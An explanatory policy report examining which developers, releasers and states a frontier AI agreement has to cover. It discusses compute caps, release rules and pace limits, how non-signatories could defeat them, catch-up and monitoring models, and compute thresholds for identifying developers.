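# Which Developers, Releasers and States a Frontier AI Agreement Must Cover

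## What frontier AI agreements limit and whom they bind

A frontier AI agreement is a treaty between states, or a joint commitment between companies, that limits how developers train, test or release frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. A state or company that has accepted the agreement's obligations is a signatory, and any other is a non-signatory. Treaty lawyers prefer "party" and "non-party" because a state's signature alone often does not bind it. The agreement's coverage is the set of states, companies and other actors that its limits bind, directly or through national law.

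Coverage matters more for AI than for most things that governments regulate. Strict rules for food factories make a country's food safer whatever its neighbours do, but a country gains much less by stopping its own companies from building a model that can break into power stations, because a foreign model can attack the same power stations over the internet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals from 2023 onwards, gives this cross-border harm as one reason why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules.

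### Weights, training and compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers too, then combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce an answer. Developers set the weights through a process called training. They start from random values, run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, and have a program adjust the weights slightly after each batch so that the next output is a little closer to the desired one.

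A finished AI model's file is close to unreadable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and notes that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Because an inspector cannot open the file and look for the dangerous part, rules have to apply to what went into the model or to what it does under test.

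Training compute is the input that regulators most often measure. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would need about four months for such a run.

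Compute appeals to treaty drafters because models built with more of it tend to be more capable, and because it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so it can be detected and counted. But it is a rough measure. As Scholefield and colleagues report, the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a scientific law, and researchers disagree about whether to count compute used after the main training run. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

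How a developer gives others access to a finished model matters as much as how it made the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). It can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, and switch the model off. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Its releaser, who is not always the developer that trained it, gives up those powers over every copy that others download. Users can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the releaser cannot recall the copies.

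Treaty drafters can easily write with closed models in mind. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, would require each state to test an emergency plan for stopping the spread of a dangerous model. One example given is withdrawing API access, which would do nothing to stop a model already stored on thousands of private machines.

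### Three kinds of limit

Proposals restrict how much compute goes into a model, which models reach the public, or how fast the best models improve. Many combine these limits, but each limit changes the behaviour of different people.

A **compute cap** is a ban on training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. There is no consensus on the threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues collected from proposed agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, though some trigger oversight rather than a ban.

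A cap on training compute would change the plans of only the few developers that train at the largest scale, but a verifiable cap would also affect people who train nothing. Scher and colleagues would prohibit concentrations of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 each) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the rate above, so the limit is well below the number of chips needed to reach that total in a practical time. Cloud companies and universities with modest clusters would have to put their hardware under inspection. Some researchers would also have to change their work, because Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms to stop models under the cap from improving. Publishing an existing model uses no training compute, so it would not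 break the cap.

A **release rule** sets a condition, such as a safety test, that a model must meet before anyone offers or publishes it, but doesn't restrict the training run. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing for compulsory testing and auditing, as with airplanes, and for blocking or reversing the release of a model that falls short. Blocking can work for both closed and open-weight models, but reversing a release works only for closed ones.

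A release rule binds whoever makes the model available to the public, whether that is the developer that sells access or a releaser that posts the weights, even if someone else trained the model. A company can therefore train a dangerous model and use it only in-house without breaking the rule. The rule can also work only as well as its safety tests, which are immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which held in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and they note that rewording the test prompts can change a model's results significantly.

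A **limit on the pace of improvement** restricts how quickly developers make their best models more capable, as in the proposal that Amodei published in September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. It binds the leading developers first and reaches into their research, chip purchases and use of AI to build the next AI, all of which affect the pace. If the limit applies only to the frontier, a developer a year behind can continue at full speed until it catches up. Signatories would also have to agree on how to measure capability, which is harder than agreeing on a count of operations.

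### How an obligation reaches a developer

All of these limits concern what developers do, and most leading developers are companies. Treaties bind states. National law has to join the two.

The rules that bind the state come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which codifies the general rules on treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. So if a government has accepted a compute cap but has no statute that lets it stop a company's training run, it must pass one, and it cannot use the missing statute as an excuse when a company exceeds the cap. In Miotti's draft, each state undertakes to prohibit development above the threshold, civilian or military, and accepts responsibility for regulating developers under its jurisdiction.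 Companies do not sign the treaty but must follow the laws their own governments pass to carry it out.

The European Union has already built such a link for a different AI treaty, the Council of Europe convention discussed below. When the EU ratified it in May 2026, it declared that it would use its own AI Act to apply the convention to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. The declaration, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, can cover foreign companies that sell in Europe. National law can thus apply to foreign companies, but it is hard to enforce against those with no business or assets to lose in the country that made the law.

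Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it, and Article 35 requires such a state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Even if 190 states accept a compute cap, the 191st may still host a training run of any size. Companies there are equally free, because the treaty reaches companies only through their governments. Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as custom, meaning a practice that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Custom usually takes years to form, which may be too slow when the developers in question may be only months apart in capability.

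A commitment between companies does not rely on the state and binds only the companies that make it. The current example is the White House Accord, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It provides for internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who will choose the auditors. All six companies are American, and developers elsewhere, such as in Hangzhou or Paris, have made no commitment under it.

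### What is in force in December 2026

No binding international limit on training frontier models is in force. The treaty mentioned most often in this connection is the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention is legally binding in form, and the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first such international treaty in its field, but it sets no limit on training and has not yet taken effect.

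Twenty states and the EU have signed the treaty, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signing only obliges a state not to act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state is fully bound once it has ratified the treaty, formally confirming its consent, and the treaty has entered into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. As of September 2026, only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot enter into force before January 2027.

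Even then, the convention would have little effect on a company planning the largest training run in history. It excludes national defence, lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, and does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of what happens before a frontier model's release falls under the research exception. States must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", tests before first use. This requirement contains the beginnings of a release rule, but each government decides its content.

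Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. The word "exemption" slightly overstates this, because each state must address the risks from private actors but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles in full to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

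The EU's AI Act binds companies and sets a compute threshold. A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties but may keep training. The White House Accord also has no compute cap, and it neither requires models to pass a test before release nor limits the pace of development. The only restraint comes from companies acting alone. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on September 28, 2026 that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because it had fallen short of safety standards in internal testing, a decision that put no duty on OpenAI's competitors.

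Suppose three leading companies find that their newest models can break into most corporate networks without human help, and agree not to offer this capability until defenders have had time to prepare. A fourth company, some months behind, has not signed the agreement and is not bound by it. It expects to reach the same level within the year and plans to publish its model's weights. A treaty would bind it only if its government had joined and had passed a law that covers publication. Once the weights are online, every customer the three companies turned away can download a model with the same capability. Who would the agreement have had to cover, and on what terms, to delay access by more than those few months?

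## How a developer outside an agreement can defeat it

The fourth company in that example can defeat the agreement just by publishing a file. Other outsiders can defeat one without releasing anything, and some without training a model. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the halt treaty described above, has listed ways that states outside the treaty could undermine it. Most of these are also open to companies, and they work against limits much milder than a halt.

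### The routes

A developer outside the agreement can defeat it by continuing to train. If it trains past the point where the signatories stopped, it defeats a compute cap by building the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. It defeats a limit on the pace of improvement once it passes the slowed frontier. From then on, the most capable models come from a developer with no obligations under the agreement, and probably a less careful one, since careful developers are the most likely to sign. The MIRI team concedes, against its own proposal, that a partial halt slows cautious developers but not reckless ones.

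The outsider may need fewer chips than the signatories had. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in their draft, would after two years produce a model that once took 9 × 10²⁴. If the outsider publishes its algorithms, developers in signatory states can also use them to train more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues expect that a state with few chips would need many years to offset the signatories' advantage through better algorithms. It might need fewer if AI does much of the research, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as starting to happen across the industry, although AI researchers need chips too.

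Publishing weights, as the fourth company does, defeats a release rule and also weakens a compute cap. Scher and colleagues accept that rules on training are no longer enough once a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running. If such a model comes from outside the agreement, signatories have to check what every large group of chips is running, which is more intrusive than looking for training runs.

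A state with no frontier developer of its own can also weaken an agreement by letting a signatory's company rent chips, open a laboratory or move its staff there. This defeats a compute cap or a limit on pace, because the training continues elsewhere. It does less harm to a release rule that applies to everyone who sells in a signatory's market, unless the company publishes the weights from its new home. The move does not have to be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. One large data centre in a small non-signatory state could therefore matter even if signatories monitored 99% of all chips.

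A developer outside an agreement can weaken political support for it by undercutting the companies it covers. Signatory companies pay for tests and audits, and they lose sales while a model waits for approval. An outsider with none of these costs can sell sooner and more cheaply, and the MIRI team expects the disadvantaged companies to lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. The same pressure can lead a government that has joined to leave. Any limit that costs signatories money is vulnerable, but a release rule is probably the most vulnerable because it directly delays sales. The outsider's model does not have to be at the frontier, as long as it is good enough for most customers.

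This route is less certain than the others, because some companies gain from rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's proposals for frontier developers, saying they let incumbents write the rules and shut out new competitors. If Le Pogam is right, the incumbents have a reason to lobby for staying in the agreement.

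Finally, an outsider can defeat an agreement by being hard to monitor. Signatories that suspect a secret project, even wrongly, may try to sabotage it, or they may abandon the agreement and race. They may also suspect another signatory of hiding its work in the outsider's territory. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Compute caps and limits on pace are the most vulnerable because training happens in private. A release rule holds up better because anyone can see a public release.

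### How long an outsider needs to catch up

Suppose an outsider's best model matches what the signatories had g months ago. Count progress in months of the pace that the frontier kept before the agreement. Once the agreement starts, the outsider makes s months of progress in each calendar month and the signatories make r, so the gap after t months is g − (s − r)t. It reaches zero when

t = g / (s − r)

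and it never does so if r is at least as large as s.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months (g = 7), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities. If the signatories halt completely (r = 0) and the outsider continues at the old frontier pace (s = 1), it catches up in seven months. If the outsider manages only 0.8 of that pace and the signatories continue at 0.5, it needs 7/0.3, or about 23 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, which would put the second catch-up time between 13 and 47 months. The speeds matter as much, since with a seven-month lag, reducing the outsider's pace from 0.8 to 0.6 triples the catch-up time to 70 months.

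The delay an agreement causes can differ from the time an outsider takes to catch up. Suppose the leaders would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months at the old pace. With the signatories at half speed, they reach it in month 24, but the outsider, with 19 months of progress to make at 0.8 of the old pace, gets there a few days earlier. The agreement therefore delays the capability by just under a year, although the outsider takes almost two years to catch up. Under a full halt with s = 1, the outsider arrives in month 19, and the delay is seven months however far off the capability was.

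The calculation is different for a release rule, because the outsider only has to match the model being withheld, which does not improve however fast the signatories train new ones. Matching it takes the outsider g/s months, or about nine when g = 7 and s = 0.8, regardless of r. A signatory can therefore stay ahead of every competitor and still fail to keep a capability out of circulation.

The lag is often shorter for commitments between companies. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay, reported by Freedom Bunker, that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called very substantial. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by delaying six weeks while a competitor continued at full speed.

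### What changes when the outsider learns from the leader

The formula treats s as fixed, but an outsider's speed depends partly on the signatories. The outsider copies their algorithms and distils their models, which means training its own models on their outputs. When the signatories stop, it has less to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted.

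The economist Li Gan built a model around this difference. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader stands at F and the follower at F_B. The follower's speed is the sum of two terms:

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

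The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a, grows at rate γ as the follower gets more chips, and rises further as the follower's models improve and help with the work. φ measures this last effect. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower learns from the leader and closes a share δ of the gap between them.

The effect of a halt is easiest to see if own research stays at a constant speed a. Call the gap G, with the value G₀ at the moment the leader stops. The follower then closes it at a + δG a month. Own research removes the same amount every month, but diffusion removes a share of what is left, so it shrinks along with the gap and vanishes when the two are level. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives a catch-up time of

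T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace covered the same gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is its lag. The catch-up time is longer than the lag if there is any diffusion. The two become equal as δ falls to zero, which gives the simple formula with r = 0 and s = 1.

If the follower is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up after the halt, the equations imply that about 80% of its progress before the halt came from diffusion and the rest from its own research. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in more than eight.

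Gan also considers a leader that slows down without stopping. The follower overtakes only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower could through its own research alone, since diffusion no longer helps once the two are level. With the numbers above, a leader at half speed would stay ahead indefinitely, whereas the simple formula with s = 0.8 had it overtaken after 23 months. But its lead would shrink towards about two months of progress. If it then halted, the follower would catch up in less than seven months, rather than the 12 it would take if the leader had halted without slowing first.

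In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion makes up 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Nobody has measured either figure. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgments and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. The model therefore shows how a follower could catch up in a year, but it isn't evidence that catching up would take that long. It also leaves out theft, although a follower that steals the leader's weights closes the whole gap in a day. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state.

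### Why a pause between rivals gets harder to keep

Gan then turns to the fear of secret projects. Two countries, a leader and a follower, have agreed to pause capability research while they continue with safety research. Each would like the pause to hold but would gain even more by advancing in secret while the other waits. Gan gives each country a payoff for every outcome:

- C = 2.5 if both pause
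- R = 1.0 if both race
- T = 3.2 for a country that advances without an answer from its rival
- S = 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances

Inspectors discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m a month. A discovery helps only if it comes within the response window w, the time the other country has before it loses its position. For a leader that fears a cheating follower, w is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the discovery comes in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country ends up in an ordinary race, with payoff R. The threat to restart is believable because R is larger than S.

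The chance of escaping discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as that chance, multiplied by the prize T − R, is no greater than C − R, the gain from cooperating. This sets a minimum rate of discovery, m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to cheat. Monitoring costs each country η for every unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating, which sets a maximum. The two are compatible only if

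ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

for both countries. Racing remains an equilibrium even then, so the condition shows that an agreement can hold, not that it will.

With Gan's payoffs and η = 27, the window has to be at least 6.89 months. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, well above that minimum. The monitoring required is light, because inspectors would need to catch only 32% of cheating attempts in time to make cheating not worth the risk. A government worried about the other 68% would want much more monitoring.

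The window shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Gan assumes both countries keep adding chips, with total compute doubling every six months. A country that cheats in the second year starts from the same frozen model as one that cheats on the first day, but with far more computing power to advance it. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the two countries does not change. In month 18.9, the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the countries gain from the pause. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about "dry tinder", its term for chips that sit unused for capability research under an international agreement.

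The date moves a long way when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, but is still six months behind | Never |
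| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The payoffs behind these months follow from the values placed on survival and control, which Gan says no evidence guides, so the months are not forecasts. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race looks so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, and the follower knows it. The window also depends on the assumption that being overtaken for a while is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale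 first.

The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, cheating becomes faster, so signatories have to pay for more monitoring or limit the chips. Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond to cheating than a clear leader and follower do, which is a problem for an agreement between companies whose capabilities are a few months apart.

Gan's game has no third country, but the same equations give an idea of how one would affect a pause. The payoff C assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe when both countries pause. If an outsider keeps racing and raises this to 15%, and the other payoffs stay the same, C falls from 2.5 to 2.35, the window has to be at least 9.8 months, and the pause can hold only until about month eight. An outsider can shorten an agreement between two other countries long before it overtakes either of them, because it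 makes pausing worth less to them.

### Estimates for an American and an American–Chinese pause

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in "around six months". If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

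Both figures rest on a single reference, the country charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which Scher and colleagues consulted in October 2025. Artificial Analysis tests models and plots the scores of each country's best ones over time. In November 2026 the page used a different index and did not state the lag in months, so readers had to estimate it from the distance between two curves.

The six-month estimate is reasonable for its date, but an estimate made a few months earlier would have been lower. Artificial Analysis' *中国人工智能现状* (2025), a report on Chinese AI in the second quarter of that year, put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. The next quarter, Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) placed over a dozen developers, mostly Chinese, "mere months behind" the leaders. Epoch AI's average of seven months is close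 to the six-month estimate, and so is Amodei's November 2026 statement that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Scher and colleagues took a lag from the charts, though, and treat it as the time the follower would need to catch up. That is correct only if the follower keeps up its old pace after the leader stops. If the AI Futures Project is right about how much China learns from American models, China would need closer to a year than six months to catch up after an American halt.

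The "couple of years" estimate is much weaker, because nobody has observed how fast a developer in a third country would progress after an American–Chinese halt. Losing its two main sources of new models and algorithms could lengthen the delay, but the developer could shorten it by starting from the best open-weight models the two countries had already published, hiring their researchers and hosting their companies. It is also unclear whether a third country would catch up before the two signatories could no longer safely trust each other. In Gan's main example, that trust fails first, after 19 months, when the third country started two years behind.

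Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, the outcome they want to prevent. Their estimates therefore cover only the time an outsider would need to catch up with the frontier. Superintelligence could follow soon afterwards or many years later.

### A two-part test for coverage

An agreement has to cover an actor if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

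1. Could the actor pass the limit while the agreement lasts?
2. Would that defeat the agreement's purpose?

An actor passes the limit if it trains above a compute cap, overtakes a frontier that a limit on pace has slowed, or makes available what signatories withhold under a release rule. It can do any of these with someone else's help, so a state with large data centres and no developers may be able to defeat the agreement through its tenants. The threat from a developer that is behind also depends on how long it needs to catch up compared with how long the agreement is meant to last. A developer 30 months behind threatens a five-year halt, but not a two-year one unless it can speed up.

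Proposals differ on how long an agreement should last. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. On Amodei's view, an agreement among American companies might achieve much of its purpose without China, particularly if their restraint also slows China down. On Lifland's view and that of Scher and colleagues, it could not, and over decades many actors that have no frontier developer today would also become able to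 pass the limit.

The second question rules out actors whose breach would do little harm. For example, a university might train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap Scher and colleagues propose. If the model is weaker than ones anybody can already download, the university has broken the limit without bringing a dangerous capability any closer.

The answer also depends on the agreement's purpose. Suppose the three companies in the earlier example hold back their models that can break into networks for four months while defenders prepare. A developer seven months behind can stay outside, since its model will arrive after the four months are over. A developer three months behind could defeat the agreement by publishing its model's weights, but perhaps not by selling access only to customers it has checked. If the purpose is instead to stop anyone from building a system that humans cannot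 control, the agreement has to cover the developer even if it never releases its model, because the danger begins when the model exists.

Signatories often will not know whether an outsider could exceed the limit. A government that refuses inspections may or may not have a secret training site. If the signatories would abandon the agreement rather than live with that doubt, the agreement must cover that government, whatever it is building.

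## Identifying developers by chips and training compute

Signatories can begin to answer the first question, whether an actor could pass the limit, by counting its chips. The training compute that an actor can use depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. In practice chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that they achieve. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that adds up to 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for each chip. Dividing a threshold by this number gives the chips needed to reach it in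 90 days:

| Training compute | H100s running for 90 days | Share of the world's AI chips | Power drawn by the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% | 45 megawatts |

The shares assume a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That total follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's holdings at about five million, or a quarter of the world's capacity. The power figures assume 700 watts for each H100, doubled because a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.

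An actor with fewer chips can do the same work if it has more time. All these numbers could be wrong by a factor of about two. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, so a developer that trains in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic might need only half as many chips. A developer that runs its cluster badly would need more chips.

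Even if signatories monitored 99% of the world's chips, the owners of the other 200,000 could still complete six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days by pooling them.

### Who is above each threshold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets low compute thresholds and limits unmonitored sites to 16 chips. Training requires approval starting at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s reach in 18 days, so a small laboratory could break the approval rule within weeks while keeping to the chip limit. It would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban on new models begins. The draft also bans fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen chips would reach in six months. The chip limit therefore protects the fine-tuning ban much less well than the ban on new models.

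Hundreds of models would have needed approval. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, and there must have been more above 10²². Few developers of large models would escape thresholds this low. But the thresholds miss people who run an existing dangerous model, people who alter one with a modest amount of fine-tuning, and researchers who find a much more efficient way to train.

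The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers a much smaller group. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above it, from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold but may have exceeded it. The list is well over a year old, and the current number is certainly higher, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

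No DeepSeek model was among the 33. DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues count as near the frontier of its time, was trained with less than half the compute of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Efficient developers like DeepSeek are the most important group that this threshold misses. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The AI Act does not cover a model that a foreign company uses only in-house outside the EU, or one that an army builds for itself.

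Developers above the threshold have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases request that they withdraw a model. It is less clear that developers outside Europe and America comply. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

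Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and other later training, according to definitions published by the California Department of Technology. Under the same definitions, a *large* frontier developer, which has the heavier duties, also had more than $500 million in combined revenue with its affiliates in the previous calendar year. The bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

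Governments can check revenue more easily than compute, since companies keep accounts anyway, but revenue is a poor guide to what a developer can build. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train at 10²⁶ FLOP and stay outside the "large" category for a year or more, as could a state laboratory. The revenue condition could also favour Chinese developers if an international agreement copied it. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The definition of a frontier developer also seems to leave out companies that do a little fine-tuning on someone else's model, because it counts the compute that the person has used or intends to use.

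In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed two models with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶, was firm, while its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, was speculative. In May 2025, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Far fewer developers would train these models, because one company often trains several.

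Some proposed treaties would allow even larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold above which training is banned, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP of total compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban at 10²⁷ would not yet have stopped any run on public record. Miotti's draft treaty, one of the two with that ban, also limits a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. That is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would restrain developers long before the limit on total compute did.

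### How well outsiders can check a developer's compute

A compute threshold identifies developers only if somebody knows how much compute they used. Outsiders can calculate this when a developer has published the size of its model and its training data, because training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it used 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

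Many developers do not publish these figures. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores, using the relation between scores and compute in models for which it knows both. For models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

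Hardware disclosures are too incomplete to identify every developer. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of the top models it examined. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to verify that a developer's reported compute is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every run.

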